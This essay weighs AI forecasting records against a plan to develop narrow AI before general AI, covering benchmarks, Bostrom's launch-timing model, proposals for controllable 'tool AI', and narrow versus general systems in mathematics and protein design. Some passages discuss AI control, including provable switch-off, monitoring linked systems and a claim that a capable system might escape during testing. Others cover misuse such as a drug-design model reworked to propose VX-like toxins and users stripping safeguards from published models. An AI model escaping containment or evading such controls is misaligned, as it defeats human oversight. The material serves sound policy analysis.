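In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model solved 6.9% of the test problems. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, more than anyone could build.

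Later that year Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, paid for a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks, with prizes for accuracy. The combined forecast for the best MATH score in June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual figure was 50.3%, which Google's Minerva reached just before the deadline. The forecasters had expected about that level in 2025.

Minerva had 5.4 × 10^11 parameters, far fewer than 10^35. Google made it by training a general language model further on mathematical text. The model wrote out its reasoning step by step, and Google had it try each problem many times and took the most common answer. Hendrycks and colleagues may have been right about what larger versions of their models could do, but their calculation did not cover these changes.

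Two of the contest's four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If those ranges had been accurate and the questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5%. However, progress was slower than expected on one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Steinhardt also noted that the forecasters had expected faster progress than he had.

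A larger tournament in 2022 had similar results. It brought together specialists in AI and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, scored the answers to four questions about AI. On average, the specialists had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists had put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, and AI reached that level in July 2025. All four questions were about mathematics or language, so the results may reflect one large surprise rather than four separate ones.

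Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. These contests support this claim for mathematics and language, but Rodney Brooks's forecasts about robots were slightly too optimistic.

Surveys cover more distant events, and their results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a survey the year before, that date was 2060. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right. The answers are some evidence of what researchers believe, but they are a poor basis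 for a plan that depends on the date.

These contests and surveys mostly concern general models. They show how well people anticipate progress in AI, but not how close a chess engine or a protein-structure predictor is to its limit.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so tracking long-run trends requires a scale that stays useful for longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model. The further a model's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher the model tends to score on it. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

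In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. Extending the slower trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146. The actual record was 174, a difference of about two years' progress at the faster rate. The forecast would have been far too low because developers had changed their methods.

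The faster trend has done much better, though recent results are above it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch's trend, fitted to the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June, gave about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

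This is weak evidence that progress has sped up again. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point". Epoch had also just changed how it calculates scores, which moved those of stronger models by about a point on average, enough to put Fable 5.2 on either side of the line. A post in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's own index, where Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. A reader replied that this fitted the pace of Anthropic's recent models.

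Progress could speed up if AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR, an evaluation group, examined this question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to the company's confidential information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Outsiders therefore have little evidence besides the trend itself for judging whether it is about to change.

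The index also has no maximum, and no score on it marks AGI or the end of progress. A forecast of 182 for late 2027 would predict how far ahead of today's models the best system will be on tests of this kind, but not which jobs it could do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The index does not cover narrow systems such as Stockfish or AlphaFold, which cannot take most of the tests, so their progress has to be measured separately.

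### Better forecasts

Anyone who forecasts AI from a trend should allow for a change of method, which greatly widens the range of plausible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster expects the index to rise by 14 points over the next year, but sees a 20% chance that its pace will increase by the same factor as in 2024, for a total rise of about 33 points. A 90% range normally leaves a 5% chance above its upper end, so the forecaster's range has to reach about 33. If they also see a 10% chance that progress will stall, the range has to start near zero. A range of 10 to 18 would be reasonable only for someone almost certain that present methods will continue to work as they have.

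When new methods cause surprises on benchmarks, scores are mostly higher than expected, because a record score cannot fall and developers can keep the old method if a new one does worse. Products that have to work in homes and on streets have more often missed their predicted dates, so forecasters should leave more room for delay.

People who make claims about limits should also name the method they mean, as David Fotland did in his remark about brute force in Go. "Models like those of 2021 will not reach 40% on MATH just by getting larger" may well be true, but "AI will not reach 40% on MATH for decades" was proved false within two years. If the method is named, readers also know to stop relying on the claim when developers start to do something else.

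A claim that AI will never do something should hardly change a forecast for 2060 if it rests only on the weaknesses of present systems, though it may still be useful for a forecast about 2028.

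## The plan to develop narrow AI first, until gains diminish

If nobody knows how far narrow AI can go, one response is to find out before building more powerful general AI. Supporters of this narrow-first plan fear that people could lose control of a general system smarter than they are, and think that narrow systems can provide most of the benefits without that risk. The plan has four steps:

1. Governments stop companies from building general AI above some level of capability.
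2. Developers build specialised systems for chosen problems, such as a particular disease.
3. Someone measures how much each further round of work on these systems adds.
4. When the gains diminish, people decide whether the things that only general AI could do are worth its risk.

The best-known supporters of narrow AI set conditions other than diminishing gains for moving on to AGI. The closest match to this plan is a series of comments in an online discussion in early 2022. The commenter wanted to ban AGI until narrow AI was exhausted and people had discussed what was left for AGI to do. The commenter expected that AGI would never add enough to justify the risk, but did not know how to enforce a ban and named no measure of diminishing returns. The first and third steps above are therefore partly a reconstruction.

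*AGI soon but narrow works better*, an essay with similar reasoning, argues that with equal data and computing power, a thousand separate narrow networks would outperform a single AGI. If that is right, banning AGI would mean giving up little, and companies would have little reason to break the ban.

### Why failed predictions support the plan

People usually justify the risks of general AI by its promised benefits, such as cures for most diseases. This assumes that narrow systems could not deliver the same benefits, which is a claim about their limits. If the claim rests only on what narrow systems do badly today, the histories of Go and protein structure prediction give little reason to trust it. A biologist in 2015 might reasonably have thought that predicting protein shapes would require a machine with a scientist's general understanding, but AlphaFold 2 predicts them without such understanding.

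The same uncertainty means nobody can promise that narrow AI will be capable enough. So the failed predictions support waiting only if people will learn something while they wait.

Suppose that general AI would bring benefits worth 100 units but that its risks subtract 30, so building it now is worth 70. Narrow AI is equally likely to turn out to be worth 90 or 40, so committing to it for good is worth 65 on average. Someone who develops narrow AI first can stay with it if it turns out to be worth 90, and otherwise move on to general AI for 70. Developing narrow AI first is therefore the best choice, worth 80 on average.

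Losses from delay can cancel this advantage. If waiting loses 20 units whenever general AI turns out to be necessary, the average drops to (90 + 50)/2, or 70, which is no better than building general AI immediately. The advantage also disappears if people can't tell whether narrow AI has levelled off or only paused.

### Conditions for moving on to general AI

Published versions of the plan differ mainly in what would have to happen before anyone built the general systems they hold back.

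The writer Karl von Wendt argued in 2023 for a shift from general AI to powerful narrow AI. He accepted that a self-improving AGI could do things no network of narrow systems could, and that building many specialised systems might cost more. But he thought an AGI with the wrong goals would almost certainly be catastrophic, so its greater ability would only make matters worse. He wanted to delay building AGI until researchers had a provable and practical solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue goals that are good for people. He suspected that no such solution exists for a self-improving AGI, in which case he would want it never to be built.

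Roman Yampolskiy, who argued for assuming the worst case about AI's limits, now wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, meaning general AI far more capable than people. On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, he compared a method for controlling such a system to a perpetual motion machine. Such a method would have to work without a single mistake, however the system was later improved and whatever hackers and malicious users tried. He would still allow narrow systems, including superhuman ones. On another podcast, Triggernometry (2026), he proposed building them for one disease at a time, with protein folding as the example to follow.

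Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who help run the Future of Life Institute, would permit what they call "tool AI", which people can control. Aguirre sets out his version in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, and Tegmark published his in 2024.

| Version | What developers may build meanwhile | Condition for building the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Comments of 2022 | Narrow AI | Narrow AI shows diminishing returns, and people then discuss what AGI would add |
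| Von Wendt | Narrow AI, with safety rules | Researchers provably solve alignment |
| Yampolskiy | Narrow AI, even if superhuman | None for general superintelligence |
| Aguirre | Controllable tools, some of them general | Developers can guarantee that AGI is safe and beneficial |
| Tegmark | Any AI that meets national safety standards | Developers show with numbers that they can control AGI |

All but the first of these conditions concern safety. Diminishing returns from narrow AI would show that its users had less to lose by moving to general AI, but general AI might be just as dangerous as before. The plan addresses this danger only in its last step, when people weigh the risk, and no earlier step requires anyone to reduce it. A government could close this gap by requiring that nobody build AGI until narrow AI has fallen short and researchers know how to control AGI.

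The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller supported von Wendt with an analogy from biology. Stem cells can turn into many other kinds of cell, but they are especially likely to cause cancer. An adult body has more than 30 trillion cells, of which only about 200,000 are stem cells. Miller would keep the number of AGIs closer to zero until people understand much better what they are doing. But adults still need stem cells, because specialised blood cells wear out and only stem cells can keep replacing them. So the analogy fits a world with a few closely guarded general systems better than a world with none.

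### What counts as a controllable tool

Aguirre describes AI systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. A bidding program may act autonomously, but it is neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre regards systems with only one of these properties as the least worrying, and thinks those with two need major effort to manage. He would forbid systems that are strong in all three. His tool AI therefore includes general systems at about human level, and powerful systems that only answer questions.

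He sets two conditions for control. People must stay closely involved in what the system does and make the important decisions themselves. If the system acts on its own at all, its developers must also guarantee that it will stay within set limits. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

Tegmark's standard is similar. Makers of jet engines have to show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and he wants AI companies to bear the same burden of proof. For the most dangerous systems, his rules would cover development as well as release, as rules do for research that could start a pandemic. When a reader asked whether tool AI was safer, he replied that he had defined it as controllable, so a system without a numerical guarantee would not qualify. Someone objected that "tool" usually suggests something that does not act on its own. On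 Tegmark's definition, an autonomous general agent would count as a tool if its makers could prove that they controlled it.

Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can supply some of the guarantees. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expects AI to extend this to much larger ones. One property to prove might be that a person can always switch the program off. It is much harder to prove that a protein-design system will never design a harmful protein, because the proof would need an exact description of everything that harms a human body. So proof could help keep a system within its limits without showing that its output is safe.

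### People who die while they wait

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore compares building one to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Bostrom's simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives and goes well, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy if

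(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, to 60, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

This model compares launching now with never launching, so it is mainly an argument against a permanent ban. To study delays, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls as safety research progresses. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by about a fortieth. If the risk of disaster is 20%, it would have to fall to about 18% in that year. If the risk is only 1%, a year's delay can't be worthwhile, since even perfect safety would raise the chance of success by no more than about a hundredth.

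In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is under ten years. An early launch is best when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. The best delay is longest when research moves at a moderate pace or the risk starts out very high. It grows if people care less about benefits in the distant future, unless life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

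Bostrom also disagrees with the narrow-first plan about when to pause. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have an AGI to study, very rapidly for weeks or months and then fairly rapidly for about another year. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. With a long period of narrow AI, most of the waiting would happen before AGI exists, when researchers have only weaker systems to study.

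Yampolskiy would reply that a pause at that stage may come too late. He argued on The Great Simplification that a sufficiently capable system is already dangerous during testing and might escape before anyone decides whether to release it. Bostrom's schedule works only if developers can contain the system while they study it, so the disagreement is largely about whether they can.

Supporters of waiting acknowledge that it has a downside. Aguirre calls the longer wait for cures "a real cost", but says almost everyone would still receive the benefits eventually. Tegmark thinks waiting another couple of decades would be worth it. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in 20 years, so "almost everyone" is an overstatement if the wait is that long.

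A better reply is that narrow AI may save many of these people itself. Bostrom imagines that medicine is about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for AGI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten years. He doubts that such progress will come soon, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. But treatments designed by a superintelligence would presumably face some of the same delays, though in his basic model everyone's risk of death falls as soon as the launch succeeds.

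Bostrom's calculations count only people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction becomes a far greater loss, and his earlier work found that this can justify very long delays. The best launch date also varies among people alive today, because someone who is old or seriously ill has more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old.

### From tools to agents

A company that can sell general AI has little reason to stop at narrow systems. On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy put the value of the labour that general AI could replace at about $10 trillion a year. Investors who have paid for a share of that market will not be satisfied with medical tools alone. Aguirre expects the industry to stay enormous even with limits on general AI, because companies would compete to make smaller systems better and more specialised. That may be true of the industry, but a company whose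 valuation depends on replacing most workers would still lose a great deal.

Generality may also be the cheaper way to make a product. In the discussion of *AGI soon but narrow works better*, one reader imagined a company connecting an existing general model to inexpensive robot hardware and giving it a file of rules to follow, instead of training a new system for each job. The author replied that software can now design narrow systems automatically, so a narrow system for any particular job would be ready first and would already have taken the market. Whether this holds depends on how much the jobs have in common. A factory that repeats one operation a million times can justify its own system, but a household robot meets a slightly different task every few minutes.

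Even companies that start with narrow tools have reason to make them more autonomous. Suppose an insurer buys a program that drafts replies to claims for an employee to check. The program improves until the employee approves nearly every draft, and checking becomes the slowest part of the work. The insurer then lets the program send routine replies, and later request documents and make small payments. Each change saves money and looks minor, but together they turn the tool into an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own.

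The essay proposes a technical barrier. Developers normally freeze a network's internal settings when they release it, so the network can't learn anything permanent afterwards. The essay concludes that a frozen network could not carry out a plan with several stages, because it would not know which steps it had finished. A reader pointed out that useful systems need some memory of earlier events, and that this memory makes complex plans possible. The reader was right, as today's agents work through long tasks with frozen networks by keeping records of what they have done.

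Developers can also link narrow systems together. Von Wendt warned that such a network might come to behave like an AGI, with plans of its own. Aguirre regards linked systems as a promising way to build tools, because people can monitor what passes between the parts. He accepts that the whole might be very general and very capable even if no single part is. A rule that each part must be narrow would permit both kinds of system, so a regulator would have to examine the combined system.

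An exemption for narrow AI also gives companies a reason to describe broad systems as narrow. A "research assistant for biology" might need to read papers, write code, order materials and negotiate with suppliers, which would give it most of the abilities of a general assistant.

Yampolskiy thinks the leading companies might accept a limit that applied to all of them, because each believes the others would take its place if it stopped alone. He mentions a letter in which about 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the government for a way to slow down together. The letter suggests some support for a common limit, although the employees who signed it may not represent the people who control the companies.

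### Competition between states

Governments face a similar problem, but no higher authority can impose a limit on them. Konstantin Kisin, a host of Triggernometry, raised the objection to Yampolskiy that even if superintelligence would eventually kill everyone, weaker versions would be powerful weapons in the meantime, and a country that held back might be at the mercy of one that did not.

Yampolskiy agreed that this makes sense while AI is a tool below human level, since better drones win battles. But once a system is superintelligent and nobody controls it, he said, it no longer matters which country built it. Tegmark similarly argues that both sides in a race to AGI lose as soon as either finishes, so each government should ban uncontrollable systems at home for its own sake. The United States and China would then have a shared interest in making other countries do the same.

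The argument is sound for governments that think disaster is nearly certain. A government that puts the risk at 10% may worry more about the other 90%, in which a rival controls the most powerful technology. So whether states would hold back depends on how their leaders judge the danger, and those judgements differ. Yampolskiy suspects that China would stop if the United States signalled that it was not in a race. He points to the concern expressed by Chinese scientists and the technical training of Chinese politicians, but these are weak evidence of what the country would do under pressure.

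States would also need to check that others were complying. From the outside, a general system may look much like a large collection of good narrow ones, and both run on the same kinds of chips. Aguirre favours limits on computing power, enforced partly by security features built into the chips. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than generality. But a limit on computing power would catch some large narrow systems and miss some small general ones, as Europe's threshold for general-purpose models does.

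A successful agreement would still leave room for an arms race in narrow AI. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because, he says, commanders want to stay in control of their weapons. So two countries could fully comply with the plan while competing to build better drone swarms.

### Dangers of narrow AI

The case for the plan depends on not knowing how far narrow AI can go, and that uncertainty applies to harms as well as benefits. Someone who argues that past claims about limits were so often wrong that a narrow system may one day cure cancer can't also assume that a narrow system will never design a new plague.

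In biology and chemistry, the same ability can often be used to help or to harm. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-design company showed this in 2022. Their software proposed new molecules and normally penalised those it predicted to be toxic. When they changed it to reward toxicity, it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of them, and making and delivering a chemical weapon takes much more than a design. But the software was narrow, and nobody lost control of it.

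A narrow system could also change the world as much as a general one. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives the example of a fairly narrow system that only searches through possible arrangements of atoms. Such a system would not need to understand people or politics to find something its users could turn into a weapon.

A tool that finds security flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers. Defenders have to find and fix every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Aguirre proposes a national programme that would use AI to rewrite existing software so that people can prove it is secure. That would favour defenders in the long run, but attackers could use the same tools while the work was under way.

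Von Wendt recognises that narrow AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or run oppressive states. He thinks these dangers are easier to manage because a narrow system usually needs a person to give it a problem and apply the result, so governments can control it by controlling its users. This is a real advantage, since a system such as a protein-structure predictor has no plans that could conflict with an order to switch it off.

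But controlling users requires controlling access. Aguirre notes that someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable AI system could do the team's work without needing to be persuaded. If its developers publish the model for anyone to modify, users can usually remove its safeguards. He therefore wants strict limits on what developers may publish, like those on details of nuclear weapons.

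One of Yampolskiy's own arguments raises a further difficulty for the plan. He says developers can test a narrow tool that schedules flights because they can list the ways it might go wrong, such as booking a departure after the traveller needs to arrive. He then asks how anyone could guarantee that a system capable of new science would invent nothing harmful. A superhuman system for curing cancer would also do new science, even if it worked only on cancer. The flight scheduler is easy to test because its task is simple and well understood, and many of the narrow systems the plan needs would lack that advantage.

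Diminishing returns are a poor signal for when to stop work in dangerous fields. Under the plan, developers keep improving a system as long as the gains are large, but a system for designing viruses could become too dangerous to accept long before its progress slows. Such fields would need their own limits on capability and access, with a date or capability level at which work stops even if the system is still improving.

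Dangerous narrow systems would also weaken the case for a long wait. Bostrom thinks that specialised AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, allow huge swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between countries until they go to war. In his model, a higher risk of death before AGI shortens the best delay, but doubling the risk shortens it only modestly. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* quotes someone much more pessimistic, who expects a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely because people will kill themselves with synthetic biology. If narrow AI made that outcome more likely, people might turn to general AI for protection long before narrow AI had reached its limits.

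## Whether narrow systems or general ones broke the barriers

The case for developing narrow AI first rests partly on a history of broken barriers, but general systems broke some of them. When a general model does something that experts thought no machine could do, this shows that AI can do it, but not that narrow AI can. A mathematician who doubted in 2025 that any machine could soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was wrong about AI in general but may still be right about systems built only for mathematics.

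A general model's success at a task provides a little evidence about what narrow systems can do. It shows that some machine can do the task, so anyone who still expects narrow systems to fail needs a reason specific to narrow systems. The usual reason is that the task requires knowledge from outside its field.

### Sorting the breakthroughs

The table sorts the main cases by what the finished system could do, whatever method its developers used.

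| Barrier | System | Kind | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion (1997) | Deep Blue | Narrow | None |
| Beating a top Go professional (2016) | AlphaGo | Narrow | None |
| Mastering chess, Go and shogi with one method (2017) | AlphaZero | Narrow | One learning method, but a separate network for each game |
| Predicting protein shapes (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | None |
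| Solving half of the MATH problems (2022) | Minerva | Unclear | A general language model with further training on mathematics |
| Choosing the right meaning of "pen" | Chatbots | General | Dedicated translation systems had already improved a great deal |
| Silver-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad (2024) | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Narrow | DeepMind used general models to build them |
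| Gold-medal score at the Olympiad (2025) | Models from OpenAI and Google | General | A narrow system did equally well |
| Disproving the unit-distance conjecture (2026) | An OpenAI model | General | None |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Claude models | General | A mathematician worked with them |

In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2021) used AlphaZero as an example of how generality comes in degrees. DeepMind applied the same learning method to chess and then to shogi (Japanese chess), and it reached championship strength at both. But it could not have learned to design rockets, because a computer can't practice rocket design by playing against itself millions of times. A network that AlphaZero has trained on chess can't play Go, and for the narrow-first plan the trained network matters more than the method, because people would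 use the network and governments would regulate it.

The clearly narrow successes are in games and in prediction from large sets of measurements, while the general ones are in language and mathematics. This pattern may reflect what developers chose to build rather than which fields each kind of system suits, because they have mostly used one kind in each field. Mathematics is more informative, because both kinds of system have attempted the same tests.

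### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which only proves theorems in plane geometry. One part of the program mechanically derives every consequence it can from the given facts. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a small neural network suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the program tries again. DeepMind trained the network on 100 million artificial examples, without help from a general model. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

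AlphaProof followed in July 2024 and covered other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and DeepMind's training method reinforced whatever led to a valid proof. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some problems took the system up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six.

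General models passed that score a year later. An experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, earning a gold-medal score of 35 points. They worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems, so its preparation was partly specialised. Narrow AI had also improved, to about the same level on this test. Aristotle, a system that the start-up Harmonic built for mathematics, solved five of the six problems too and wrote its proofs in Lean.

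The surprises of 2026 came from open problems. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. He conjectured that, for any fixed δ above zero, the maximum number eventually stays below n^(1+δ). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements that exceed the bound for some fixed δ, and Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) credits the proof to "a new general-purpose reasoning model" and says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies.

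Whether the model was narrow or general is nearly as clear for ten further results, on topics from sphere packing to quantum complexity. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes them to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model". OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as a general product.

OpenAI's later announcements are less explicit. In September it published a proof that the standard equations for the flow of fluids can break down, which settled the Navier–Stokes problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the 372 results of October to an "internal frontier model", without calling it general-purpose or describing its training. The model is probably general, since OpenAI plans to release it and says it also tests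 its frontier models on other sciences. But a general model can still have had an enormous amount of training in mathematics.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Some of the recent results came from people who relied heavily on AI.

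djbinder found no support for the idea that the models were mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which a narrow program could also do. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21%, among OpenAI's October results. They also report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9% of them. Of the 372 results, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases.

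General models therefore account for most of the 2026 surprises whose origin is known. They are poor evidence about how far narrow AI can go, because nobody appears to have given a narrow system the same problems and similar resources. The unit-distance proof suggests one reason not to rule out narrow systems. It surprised specialists in both geometry and algebraic number theory by using ideas from the second to solve a problem in the first, but a system trained on all of mathematics and nothing else would have been trained on both.

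### Designing proteins

In biology, by contrast, specialised systems kept improving after AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. Other specialised tools design new proteins, often small ones that bind to a chosen target, for example to block a signal that drives a disease. RFdiffusion, which researchers at the University of Washington published in 2023, generates a shape that should fit the target. A second specialised model then chooses the amino acids, and a third screens out designs that look unlikely to work.

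In November 2026 OpenAI tried the first step with a general model. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models designed protein structures by reasoning and writing code. For one target, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026), the model proposed two ways the proteins might interact, then wrote programs to explore which shapes and amino acids would support those interactions. Specialised models supplied the final sequences and selected the candidates to test. The company Onava made 322 of the proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed signs of binding.

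The natural comparison is with RFdiffusion, whose original paper reported a success rate of 19%. Both figures come from a chain of tools in which specialised models chose the sequences and screened the designs, so the main difference is what generated the shapes. But the targets also differed, and only three of RFdiffusion's five were among OpenAI's (PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA). A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), gives OpenAI's results for each target. Only 9 of the 35 successes were on those three, while 18 were on IL-17A alone. If OpenAI divided its designs evenly, about 64 to a target, its success rate was 28% on IL-17A and under 5% on the three shared targets. On the same targets, the general model may therefore have been further behind than the headline figures suggest.

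RFdiffusion is also no longer the best specialised tool. BindCraft, published in *Nature* in 2025, had success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

The general models did better in computer tests.

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins, tested in a laboratory | 10.9% | RFdiffusion, 19% on partly different targets |
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
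| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | Proteina, 17.1% |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | DiffDock-L, 50% |

The 43.7% came from an unreleased research model. GPT-6.2, which designed the proteins tested in the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that task. A general model may also do well on some of the tests from memory, since it may have read about the proteins in them. A computer test only predicts whether a designed protein will work, so the laboratory result deserves more weight.

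OpenAI's second laboratory experiment needed less outside help. GPT-6.2 rewrote the parts of six small antibody fragments that attach to a target called IL-4Rα, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound. In a related test on five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned pieces (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9% partly because the task is easier. The starting proteins already worked, and the model only had to change them without stopping them from binding.

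### Where specialised systems still lead

The same study found, as oaoage reports, that OpenAI's models are poor at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task that made AlphaFold 2 famous. So six years after AlphaFold 2, biologists who want a structure still have good reason to use a specialised system.

Weather forecasting is another example. DeepMind's GenCast, trained on 40 years of weather records, produces a set of possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead. In results published in December 2024, it beat the leading physics-based forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, such as temperature or wind speed at a given height and lead time. One forecast took eight minutes on a single specialised chip. Google reported in November 2025 that GenCast's successor, WeatherNext 2, beat it on 99.9% of the combinations of variable and lead time tested. The European Centre for Medium-Range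 Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physical one in February 2025.

These studies compare narrow AI with physics or with older narrow AI. There is little evidence on how well a general model would forecast the weather from the same measurements, because developers have had little reason to test it. The state of the atmosphere is represented as a grid of millions of numbers, and most writing about the weather would not help a model predict the next grid. A company that wanted its chatbot to answer questions about tomorrow's rain would connect it to a weather model.

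### Broad knowledge or more money

One explanation for why general models overtook narrow ones in mathematics but not in weather forecasting is that broad training supplies knowledge a narrow system lacks. Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) raises this as an objection to Eric Drexler, a researcher who expected the future to contain many superhuman services, each confined to its own job. Alexander recounts that Drexler's view fits the history of machines, since a car, a crane and a gun each do one thing far better than a human body that has to run, lift and fight. But some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from. People manage them with common sense, which they acquire from thousands of unrelated activities. Drexler agreed that such tasks need broad knowledge but thought that a service could have it without pursuing goals of its own. That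 may reduce the danger, but a service with such broad knowledge is no longer narrow in the sense that matters here.

There is some experimental evidence that knowledge carries over between fields. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained small language models with and without computer code in their training data. Including code raised the models' scores by up to 8% on tests of reasoning in ordinary language, which contained no code.

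The other explanation is that general models have received far more money and computing power. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model on text that was about half financial. GPT-4 later beat it easily on questions about company accounts. By outside estimates, OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as much computing power to train GPT-4, so its breadth may not be the reason it did better.

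The Navier–Stokes proof also took a lot of resources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents, or copies of the model working in parallel. The agents took 88 hours, and ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. Few narrow systems have had that much money to spend on one problem.

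Yet most of the mathematical results were cheap. The ten results from Astra took about $2,000 in tokens in total. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each cost between $100 and $1,000. So a large budget for each problem can't explain most of what happened in 2026.

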